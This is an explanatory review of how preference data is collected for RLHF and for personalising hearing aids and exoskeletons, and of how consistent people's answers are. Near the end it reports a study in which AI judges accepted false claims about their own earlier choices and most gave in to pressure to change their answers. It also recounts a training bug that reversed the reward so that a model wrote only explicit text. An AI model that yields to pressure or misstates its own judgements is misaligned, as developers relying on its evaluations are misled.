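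This method has a proven limit on regret, the total utility lost by not using the best policy from the first round. When the penalty is weak, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. The proof covers a fixed list of replies without prompts, which is far simpler than a chatbot. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* studies methods with no exploration bonus, which rely on the randomness in the policy's own replies. Whether a bonus is worth adding probably depends on how often the policy produces good replies by chance.

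### Starting from answers that already exist

A developer who already has a preference dataset can keep using it when they start collecting preferences during training. Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons with their old ones before each retraining, and the best version in Wolf and colleagues' simulation did the same. The old comparisons teach the reward model to recognise poor outcomes that the improved policy may no longer produce, and the new ones cover the policy's current behaviour.

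Existing answers may come from people of unequal skill. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) accounts for this with a method called warmPref-PS, which first uses those answers to estimate what people want, giving more weight to competent raters.

The system then learns online. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, acts as if it were true, and updates its belief based on the response. It mostly tries likely hypotheses, but occasionally tries others. In a simplified setting, starting from the old answers reduced regret significantly. Agnihotri also compared the method with two offline methods and concluded that the best results require online learning when the best policy is very different from the starting one.

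Another approach updates the reward model without asking people more questions. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method that retrains the reward model alongside the policy, using the policy's latest replies and the reward model's own scores. This avoids the expense of new human judgments and may help the reward model adapt to new kinds of text. But nobody has judged those replies, so if people's existing answers don't indicate that 200-word summaries are too long, the update has no obvious way to add that information.

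### What continual questions cost

Lambert says the two main challenges with preference data are that it is expensive and complicated to collect and that it should cover the current model's own output. Asking throughout training helps the data cover that output, but it makes collection more expensive and complicated.

If a project collects its answers in *k* equal rounds and after each round retrains the reward model on all the answers so far, it processes (*k* + 1)/2 times as many answers as a single training run would. That is 4.5 times as many for eight rounds and about 50 times as many for a hundred rounds. The policy needs retraining too. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches for this reason. Small updates after each batch avoid starting over, but they risk the collapse that Asghari and colleagues had to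 fix.

**Dependence on raters.** Ziegler and colleagues' system paused training whenever it had too few answers, and was designed to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers. Christiano and colleagues used contractors who worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate answers on a narrow range of behaviour. They attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

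Asking throughout training can make people's answers harder to check. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have influenced the reward model. They also failed to notice that labellers seemed to be using copied text as a shortcut for judging accuracy, which they blame partly on collecting answers during training. The finished policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

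**Debugging.** A fault in data collection, reward-model training or policy training could break the entire run. In one case, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. People were asked questions throughout training, but this gave them no way to stop it.

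After this experience, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting preferences in periodic batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. This leaves time for checks and lets developers work on one part at a time. But within each round, the policy can still drift away from the latest preference data. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) calls this shift largely unaddressed and builds on work that treats reward learning and policy learning as one coupled problem.

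Collecting preferences in batches also lets developers change the questions. In Bai and colleagues' data on harmful requests, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies. The resulting models learned to avoid harm but not to respond well, and at one stage recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More choices of this kind would not have shown the model what a good response looks like, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply instead.

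*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Meta, where developers built 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They changed their questions to annotators as new failures and features appeared, but always asked about needless refusals and repetitive replies. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long trials. The project had no comparison in which developers stopped asking, so it shows that collecting preferences repeatedly is workable in a large product, but not how much of the improvement this caused.

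### When is asking once enough?

Asking once can be enough when the policy doesn't have to change much. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happier or more descriptive style. With 5,000 answers, the offline and online versions were nearly tied, at 50% to 50% for happiness and 48% to 52% for description. Even 20,000 offline answers brought no clear improvement over 5,000. The original model could already write cheerful sentences, and a penalty kept the tuned model from moving too far from it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such styles may take very little data to learn.

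Asking once also makes sense when the outcomes are fixed, as when someone wants help choosing from an existing set of photos. The system can then ask about the same photos it will later recommend. This removes the mismatch between early and late outcomes, though the person's preferences may still change.

In other cases, a developer can start with one round and test whether another is needed. People compare the tuned policy's replies with the starting policy's replies to the same prompts, and the developer checks whether they prefer the new replies as often as the reward model predicted. With 400 comparisons, chance typically shifts the measured preference rate by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. If the reward model predicts 98% and people choose the new replies 60% of the time, the policy has improved, but the reward model is no longer reliable enough for further training. If the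 two figures roughly agree, the developer can delay a second round until the policy changes again.

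## When a device adapts to one person, is a single fitting session enough?

A hearing aid has a fixed range of settings, so a clinic can ask people about the same settings they will use at home. But people may answer differently in a noisy restaurant than in a quiet clinic, or after a month of wearing the device.

In a standard fitting, an audiologist measures the quietest tones a person can hear, and a formula turns the results into gain, the amount of amplification at each pitch. If the person dislikes the sound, the audiologist adjusts it based on their description. Jensen, Hau and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach*, point out that this adjustment works only if the person can describe what they hear and the audiologist can translate that into settings. The right settings also depend on what the person is listening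 for, which a microphone can't always detect. In the same café, one person may want to follow a conversation while another wants to read in peace.

### How an app finds a setting

Jensen and colleagues tested SoundSense Learn, a feature of the phone app for Widex's EVOKE hearing aid. It adjusts the gain for low, middle and high pitches. Each of these bands has 13 possible values, which makes 2,197 combinations and about 2.4 million pairs. The app searches them in a loop:

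1. It chooses two combinations and offers them as A and B.
2. The wearer switches between them, then moves a slider between "A is much better" and "B is much better". The middle means no preference.
3. The app updates its estimate of how much the wearer would like each combination.
4. It uses all the answers so far to choose the next pair, and returns to step 2.
5. When the wearer stops, the app suggests the combination with the highest estimate. The wearer can save it for similar situations.

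The app can work with few answers because its model, a Gaussian process, assumes that a person will like similar settings about equally. If someone says that 6 decibels (dB) of extra gain at low pitches is much better than none, the model also raises its estimates for 4 and 8 dB, though by less. The slider also helps because a strong preference gives the model more information than a plain choice would. In earlier work on the method, the model usually settled on a setting within 20 comparisons.

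### Twenty comparisons for each situation

Twenty experienced hearing-aid users, with an average age of 72, used the app in 12 sound scenarios. They tried to get the best sound quality in four pieces of music, the most comfort in four noisy places, and the clearest speech in four conversations. Each adjustment took 20 comparisons, so each person made 240 in a visit of about two hours.

The hearing aids sat on a manikin in a room with loudspeakers, while participants listened through headphones next door. Jensen and colleagues could therefore record every result and run a double-blind comparison on another day, in which neither the participant nor the experimenter knew which setting was playing. Participants rated three settings from 0 to 100. The first used only Widex's standard formula, the second added an automatic system that adapts to the type of sound, and the third added the participant's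 own adjustments. The average ratings were:

| Goal | Formula only | With automatic system | With own adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music quality | 32.6 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| Comfort | 46.3 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Speech clarity | 47.3 | 48.6 | 49.5 |

For sound quality, only the differences for music were significant. Most of the improvement in music came from the automatic system, which turned off a noise filter that had been weakening it. For comfort, participants' own adjustments helped significantly in traffic noise, by about 10 points, but not in the three places with background chatter. Some participants said it was "impolite to listen in on private conversations", which may have made their answers less consistent.

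Six people rated their own adjustments higher than the automatic system for all three goals, and two rated them lower for all three. Jensen and colleagues think those two probably answered too inconsistently for the model to find a good setting. Widex has since added an indicator that shows whether the model has settled.

The six people who benefited throughout chose different settings for different scenarios. Even when their goal was the same, the highest and lowest gain they chose for a band differed by 9.6 dB on average. This suggests that one adjustment wouldn't suit every situation. But nobody repeated an adjustment in the same scenario, so some of the difference may come from people choosing inconsistently.

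The laboratory test also left out participants' own voices, which people hear all day. Participants raised the gain at low pitches by 5 to 6 dB on average, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have wanted less if the hearing aids had also amplified their own speech. Three of the study's five authors worked for Widex, which helped fund the study.

### What happens with fewer answers?

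*Evaluation of Hearing Aid Personalization Algorithms*, a publicly funded University of Iowa study by Jensen, Vyas and colleagues, tested how many answers are enough. In the study, 28 older adults compared recordings of speech with 15 different gain settings. Each person judged all 105 pairs four times, for a total of 420 comparisons. The researchers then used these answers to simulate each person's responses to five algorithms and checked how close each algorithm came to the person's real favourite setting.

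All five methods were inaccurate and unreliable with 5 to 15 answers. The best, called upper confidence bound, uses both how often a setting has won and how often the person has heard it. After 20 answers, its chosen setting was within 5 dB of the favourite at every pitch tested, and was one of the person's top three settings 70% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

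Two simpler algorithms did much worse. One drops the losing setting after every comparison, so it needs only 14 answers to narrow 15 settings to one, but a single careless answer can permanently eliminate the person's favourite.

The Widex app needs about 20 answers for 2,197 settings, while the best Iowa algorithm needs as many for only 15. This is partly because the app uses the similarity between settings and the strength of each preference. But the two figures also measure different things. The Widex figure shows when the model's estimate of the best setting stops changing, which can happen at the wrong setting, while the Iowa study checked the result against a known favourite.

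A single session can provide enough answers for a few situations if the person answers consistently, but a quick session with ten comparisons probably can't.

### Training a hearing aid in daily life

Hearing aids that learn from their wearers have been on sale since 2006, according to a Stanford thesis titled *Smartphone-Based System for Learning and Inferring Hearing Aid Settings*. In a 2016 paper with the same title, Aldaz, Puria and Leifer asked people for their preferences in daily life rather than in the laboratory. Sixteen adults compared settings on a phone every day for four weeks. The system could turn noise reduction on or off and make the microphones directional or equally sensitive in all directions, which gave four combinations. It stored each preference along with the type of sound, its level and the person's location, and learned to predict the best setting for each situation.

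For the next two weeks, participants compared the trained system's choices with those of the manufacturer's automatic system, without knowing which was which. As a group, the 15 people with usable data preferred the trained settings. Seven of them significantly preferred the trained settings, one significantly preferred the untrained settings, and seven had no significant preference.

This is good evidence that answers from daily life can predict later preferences, at least for some people. It doesn't show that four weeks of questions work better than one session, because Aldaz and colleagues compared the trained system only with one that had learned nothing about the person.

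Other studies have the same gap. In *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization*, Ni, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that ten people with hearing loss preferred a personalised fitting to a standard one on average. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (2024) argues that only methods that learn during use are of interest for real-world fitting. That may be right for convenience, but a single session could also have produced a personalised fitting that beats a standard one.

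### Does a clinic preference last for two weeks at home?

The most direct comparison of clinic and home is *Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference* (Lelic, Marmel and Balling, 2026), from the hearing-aid manufacturer WSA. The participants were people who came to Danish clinics for hearing aids. Before the fitting, they used a tool to compare two sound profiles, each corresponding to a real hearing aid. One profile emphasised speech and other target sounds, and the other kept more of the background. The comparison covered five everyday scenarios, including driving, a noisy restaurant and solo piano music. Participants then took both hearing aids home, alternated between them daily for two weeks, and said which they wanted to buy.

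After wearing both hearing aids, 15 of the 17 participants (88%) chose the one they had preferred in the clinic. Recommending the more popular aid to everyone would have matched only ten participants' choices. Participants wore the two aids for similar lengths of time, so unequal experience probably doesn't explain the result. One of the two participants who changed their minds chose the brand they already used.

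The study included only people for whom the tool found a preference. Lelic and colleagues cite preliminary results in which only about 40% of patients have a moderate or strong preference. People who hear little difference in the clinic may have the most to learn from a home trial, but the study provides no evidence about those it excluded.

The clinic also told participants which hearing aid matched their answers before they took both home. If the tool had no predictive value, 76% of people would have to follow its advice blindly, with the rest choosing at random, to produce 88% agreement, which seems unlikely. But if a quarter simply followed the advice, the tool's success rate among the others would be about 84%. Lelic and colleagues say that telling people reflects how clinics use the tool. That is reasonable for judging the whole procedure, but it makes the study less useful for finding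 out whether the preference itself lasted.

### What would show that one session is enough?

The 88% agreement rate is hard to interpret because the study included no same-day repeat test. If people had used the clinic tool twice in one afternoon and 90% had given the same answer both times, 88% after two weeks would suggest that daily life changes people's preferences very little. If 99% had, about one person in ten would have changed their mind because of something that happened at home.

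The sample is also small. With 15 matches out of 17, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 64% to 99%. At the lower end, roughly one person in three would take home the wrong device. With 88 matches out of 100, the interval would be about 80% to 94%.

Choosing between two hearing aids is also a much coarser decision than setting the gain. Someone could choose the same device in the clinic and at home, yet want 6 dB less gain at high pitches after a week of hearing cutlery clatter.

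A better test would have people tune their hearing aids once in the clinic and again over several weeks at home. They would then compare the two settings in daily life without knowing which was which. If they chose the clinic settings about half the time, the extra weeks added little on average. With one overall choice from each of 100 people, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 points for 17 people. Each person should also repeat the comparison many times, as in the trial by Aldaz and colleagues, because an even split could mean that some people strongly prefer the clinic settings and others strongly prefer the home settings.

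*Bridging the Translational Gap in Artificial Intelligence for Otology and Neurotology* (2026) argues that hearing aids should be judged by lasting improvements in outcomes such as speech understanding, listening effort and quality of life. People could keep the same preference for months without understanding speech any better.

### Exoskeletons and the effect of practice

Exoskeletons are motorised braces that help people move, and their wearers also need individual settings. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 people walked on a treadmill wearing an exoskeleton on each ankle. They adjusted the strength and timing of the push themselves, using an unlabelled grid on a touchscreen, rather than comparing pairs of settings.

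Participants took 105 seconds on average to find a setting they liked. When the same person repeated the task, the strength they chose varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres, while preferences across the group ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres. The timing they chose varied by 1.5% of the walking cycle, while the group's preferences ranged only from 54.1% to 59.2%. Preferred strength is therefore fairly stable for each person, at least over repeated trials, while preferred timing is less consistent relative to the differences between people.

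In the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), first-time users wanted stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and experienced users wanted more assistance than beginners did. According to the paper, these findings could help determine how often an exoskeleton needs retuning. Dephy, which makes the exoskeleton, supplied hardware and technical help.

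In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) used pairwise comparisons to tune four settings. A neural network trained on earlier users' preferences ranked possible settings, and the system offered promising ones alongside the wearer's previous choice. After fewer than 50 comparisons, the 13 participants preferred their tuned settings to random ones 88% of the time. Beating random settings is an easy test, though, and doesn't show that people would choose the same settings a week later. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, Google's X and its robotics group helped fund the work, and an Alphabet spinoff has licensed it.

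In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) used only 12 comparisons to learn six settings for a hip exoskeleton. Eight people walked for 20 seconds with each option. After a rest, they compared their preferred setting with altered versions of it. Most choices held up, but four people did not confirm their preference when the researchers changed how quickly the assistance built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice the speed of the build-up less when the strength and timing of the peak are right. If so, there is little point in asking about that speed again.

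None of these figures measures whether a person's preferences stay the same from one day to the next, which a clinic would need to know to decide on a second session. There is some reason to expect preferences to change. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people with no experience of exoskeletons found their preferred hip settings in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying a median of 30.5 settings. The paper cites an earlier study in which people needed about ten times as long, roughly 109 minutes of walking over several days, before further training stopped reducing the effort of walking.

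Early settings can still be useful. Schäfer and colleagues found that the preferred settings reduced the energy needed for walking by 16.6%, compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. Shifting any of the four timings by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change this reduction. A small error in the first session may therefore do little harm to efficiency, though it could still affect comfort.

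### Reusing answers in new situations

If preferences depend on the situation, a device could need a separate round of questions for each. At 20 comparisons per round, ten situations would take 200. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) tested whether answers from one situation can help in another.

Nine healthy adults took part in one or both of two studies. In one, six people judged 101 ankle exoskeleton settings at each of three walking speeds. In the other, six judged 26 trials of an elbow exoskeleton in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. At higher walking speeds, people tended to prefer stronger assistance that peaked earlier. Preferences were also more alike in similar situations. Based on the average trend, the correlation between a person's preferences at the slowest and fastest speeds was about 0.21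 lower than at neighbouring speeds.

Baek and colleagues then gave a model only five trials from each situation. The model either learned each situation separately or shared information between similar ones. Sharing brought its estimates closer to those from the full data, raising the correlation from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. To do as well without sharing, the model would have needed about eight trials per situation for the ankle and six for the elbow.

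Sharing can also make the estimates worse, as it did in simulations where preferences in different situations had nothing in common. For the elbow, it stopped helping by this measure once the model had 16 trials per situation, probably because the person's own answers for that situation were a better guide by then. The analysis used answers people had already given, so it remains untested whether the method would reduce the number of questions in live use.

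The elbow study also shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a change in preference. People generally preferred stronger assistance after more exercise, possibly because they were tired. But the researchers always tested the unexercised arm first, so participants were also more practiced by then. Beginners in the study by Ingraham and colleagues came to want stronger assistance through practice alone.

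### When should a device ask again?

A first session is worthwhile even if it can't settle everything, because it quickly gives people an acceptable setting. The preferences a user expresses are most likely to hold if the user is experienced and the situation is familiar.

New situations are the clearest reason to ask more questions after the first fitting. A hearing-aid wearer who tuned the device to music at home should expect to answer more questions in a busy restaurant. The app can start from answers given in a similar place, but should rely on them less as new answers come in.

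Because of habituation, first-time users need a second session after they have had time to get used to the device. The evidence is stronger for exoskeletons than for hearing aids. In the WSA study, 12 of the 17 participants were new to hearing aids, and most participants kept their original preference. However, Lelic and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks may be too short to adapt fully.

**People's bodies change**, which is a reason to ask again, but none of these studies tested this over months or years. In hearing aids, SoundSense Learn adjusts gain relative to the prescribed level. Suppose someone chose 6 dB of extra gain at low pitches, and a later hearing test leads the clinic to prescribe 4 dB more there. With the old adjustment added, the gain would be 10 dB above the original prescription, a setting the person may never have heard. The clinic should therefore check the adjustment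 whenever it changes the prescription.

Instead of repeating the whole procedure each time, a device could offer ten blind comparisons between the saved setting and a plausible alternative. Someone with no preference would have only about a 1% chance of picking the saved setting nine or more times, so that result would be a good reason to keep that setting. If the person mostly picks the alternative, the device should start a new round of questions. An even split suggests that the person can't hear much difference or doesn't mind it, so more questions about those two settings would probably waste their time.

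## How consistent are people's answers?

A hearing-aid wearer compares the same two settings in the same room on Monday and Thursday. She picks A the first time and B the second. She may have preferred A all along and pressed the wrong button on Thursday, which is a slip. The settings may sound so alike to her that she picks more or less at random. She may have had no preference on Monday and formed one while listening and answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Or she may have liked A on Monday and changed her mind by Thursday.

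Two answers can't separate these explanations, but a longer series sometimes can:

| Cause | Eight answers to the same question | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A A A B A A A A | Keep A |
| Near indifference | A B B A B A A B | Treat the options as about equal |
| Preference formed while answering | A B A B B B B B | Give the earliest answers less weight |
| Change of mind | A A A A B B B B | Switch to B |

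Real series of answers are rarely this clear. Someone who answers a question eight times by flipping a coin has a 7% chance of giving the same answer at least seven times, which looks like a firm preference with at most one slip.

### The same choices over ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected unusually long series of answers. On ten days over two weeks, they asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like age-related life expectancy after the transplant, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 pairs. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

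Stability is the share of a person's answers to a pair that favoured the patient they picked more often. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. Participants scored at least 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% on the three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

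Slips probably explain little of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They could have missed some slips, but careless clicks should be fast, and people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

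Near indifference is a better-supported explanation for inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each characteristic, then calculated how differently that person valued the two patients in each pair. On the contested pairs, people's answers were more stable when this difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The estimated weights are based partly on the same repeated answers used to measure stability, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

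The evidence that people changed how they decide is weaker. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated person who always followed one rule, the figure was 88.6%, since 60 answers aren't enough to recover a rule exactly. The researchers take the difference to mean that people's decision-making changed between sessions. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and a real person with constant preferences who answers close calls inconsistently would also fall short of 88.6%.

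### Agreeing with yourself and agreeing with other people

In one of the contested pairs, 53% of all answers favoured the same patient, so two answers drawn at random from the whole group would match only about half the time. But the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from people who held different views fairly firmly.

When each person answers only once, a developer can't tell whether people firmly disagree with each other or waver in their own answers. Asking each person again and averaging the answers helps if they waver. If they firmly disagree, asking again only confirms the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whether to serve the majority or adapt to each person.

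Boerstler and colleagues also compared models of different people, which agreed on 73.4% of pairs. They were surprised that this was only about six points below the agreement between models of the same person. But the comparison understates the gap, because the models of different people each learned from all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models of the same person each learned from a single session and so were less precise.

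The human baseline in one study of AI judges is easy to misread because it depends on which answers people compared. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the two judgements failed to match 14.5% of the time when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 33.2% of the time when they all came from one capable model.

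Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different annotators so that people couldn't rely on memory. The figures therefore reflect both disagreement between people and any effect of the order. They also count it as a mismatch when one annotator chose a tie and the other had a preference. The best AI judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had mismatch rates of 7.2% and 25.0%, but it judged both orders itself, so these results don't show that it was more consistent than a person would be with themselves.

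### A retest after three days

A small retest directly measured test–retest agreement for chatbot replies, meaning how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. It was part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people like replies that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants supplied their own ChatGPT questions, and language models answered each one with and without the chatbot's memories of that person. Participants then compared the two replies on a five-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

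| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68% |

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because the answers come from only ten people. The 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance, though it fits the kidney study, where people changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences.

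Agreement of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the answers are right. Suppose that each person has a stable preference on every pair, and that each answer reports it correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the other answers. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

This gives *p* = 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so each answer is right 80% of the time. If the system asks three times and takes the majority answer, it is right about 90% of the time, because all three answers are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time. Asking five times would raise this to 94%.

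Under the same assumptions, a reward model that represented someone's preferences perfectly would still predict only 80% of their individual answers. The reward models that Bai and colleagues trained typically predicted 70% of human choices correctly, so their accuracy may be closer to the achievable limit than it looks.

Real errors are more likely on some questions than others, and this can remove the whole benefit of asking again. Suppose a person has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and never errs on those, but answers at random on the other 64%. If asked everything twice, they repeat their answer on all of the first group and half of the second, so total agreement is 36% + 32%, again 68%. But the majority of three random answers is also random, so two extra answers per question gain nothing. A developer who knows only the 68% can't tell this case from the one where the majority of three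 answers is 90% accurate.

Errors aren't independent either. Someone who always picks the longer reply will make the same mistake on Thursday as on Monday, and someone who remembers Monday's answer may repeat it. Both raise agreement without making the answers more accurate. Even in the equation, high agreement doesn't imply accuracy, because *p* = 0.2 is also a solution, which means that people who are right only 20% of the time agree with themselves as often as people who are right 80% of the time.

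The assumption that preferences are stable may also be wrong. If nobody made an error but people changed their minds about 32% of the pairs in three days, agreement would still be 68%.

Some of the mismatches in this retest may be ties rather than reversals. People had preferred one reply in every pair in the table, but the second time they could choose "about the same", which counts as a mismatch. In the study as a whole, people chose it 18% of the time. If they chose it equally often in the retest, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches were ties and only 10 or 11 were reversals. Agreement would then be about 83% among the pairs where people picked a side both times, and accuracy, by the same equation, would be 91%.

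### People who don't notice a swapped choice

Some researchers question whether people have stable preferences to report. Their best-known evidence is choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In a 2005 experiment with photos of faces, people noticed only 13% of these swaps when they happened.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with the kind of question that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty online participants each chose between two AI replies 20 times. After four of those choices, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

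Wu also analysed the explanations for the 182 swaps that drew no objection. In 42 of them, people defended a choice they hadn't made by praising something found only in the swapped-in reply. In 69, they described the reply they had originally chosen, and the other 71 were too vague to classify. Of the 111 explanations that could be traced to one reply, 62% therefore matched the original choice. Nine participants who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people evidently noticed but said nothing at the time.

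The 91% is therefore a poor measure of how often people lack a preference. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked an hour ago and still pick the same one tomorrow. The participants saw only one reply on the second page and had no chance to choose again, so the experiment tested their memory and their willingness to object. Wu leaves test–retest stability, or whether people give the same answer when asked again, to future work. The result does show that people's explanations are weak evidence of why they chose, which matters for systems that ask for reasons. Wu also cites earlier work in which people chose between faces, had their choices swapped, and carried the swapped choices over into later ones. That work is better evidence that a question can create a preference.

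The second experiment tested whether AI judges would be safer. Wu had 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 choose between replies and give reasons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other reply. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had given no reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six of the 15 models still almost always objected.

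Pressure was much more effective than misinformation at changing the models' answers. Wu told the models their real choice, said that the other reply was much better, and suggested they reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid data for this test, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This is evidence that these models comply too easily, and a good reason not to show a judge which answer the developer wants.

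In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the answers. Reversing 16% of the answers halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected replies, and a larger model's gap halved at 33%. But the small model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of answers reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

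The Bradley–Terry model should become less confident when answers are noisier, though, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily damage. If people choose one reply 90% of the time and 20% of the answers are then reversed, that reply's share of the answers drops to 74%. The gap in latent utility shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05, but the better reply still scores higher. The reward model became useless for selecting replies when Wu reversed half of the answers, which leaves no information in them.

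Reversing the 30% of answers on the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing the 30% on the clearest ones. This is worrying because people waver on close pairs. But Wu reversed every answer in that group, whereas someone who can't decide would still get about half of them right.

The experiments also can't be combined to estimate how many real training answers are wrong. Participants made their original choices before the swap, and an ordinary annotation project would have stored those choices correctly. A 91% rate of unnoticed swaps is compatible with either 5% or 30% of the stored answers being mistakes.

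### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. When people construct a preference, by contrast, they weigh real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the moment and the wording.

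Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 pairs of ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

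These counts can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the search kept only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could think of a reason for someone to have a preference. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so all 18 inconsistent ratings of such exchanges counted as non-attitudes. But the person who rated the greeting at both 10 and 100 might simply have had no settled idea of what the numbers meant for a greeting. She might still choose it over an insult every time, so a comparison could reveal a stable preference.

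Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This fits a constructed preference, but it could also be a mistake. The average ratings for the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points, so people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

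In the paper, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers measured inconsistency without asking anyone the same question twice. For each person and each topic, such as privacy, they divided the variation in the person's ratings within the topic by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings.

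Suppose someone rates five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests range from harmless to dangerous, and their ratings on everything else vary just as much. Their ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 without reading past the topic gets a perfect score of 0. The measure may therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge each request.

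The half of annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. (It is unclear how the 17 relates to the headline figure, since it is 18.7% of 91 requests and 18.5% of 92.) Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts on borderline requests, so comparing the results with that would show how much the consistency measure adds.

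The result shows that the choice of annotators can change a safety label, but not that the excluded people had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical answers, and that nobody has tested whether this filtering improves a reward model.

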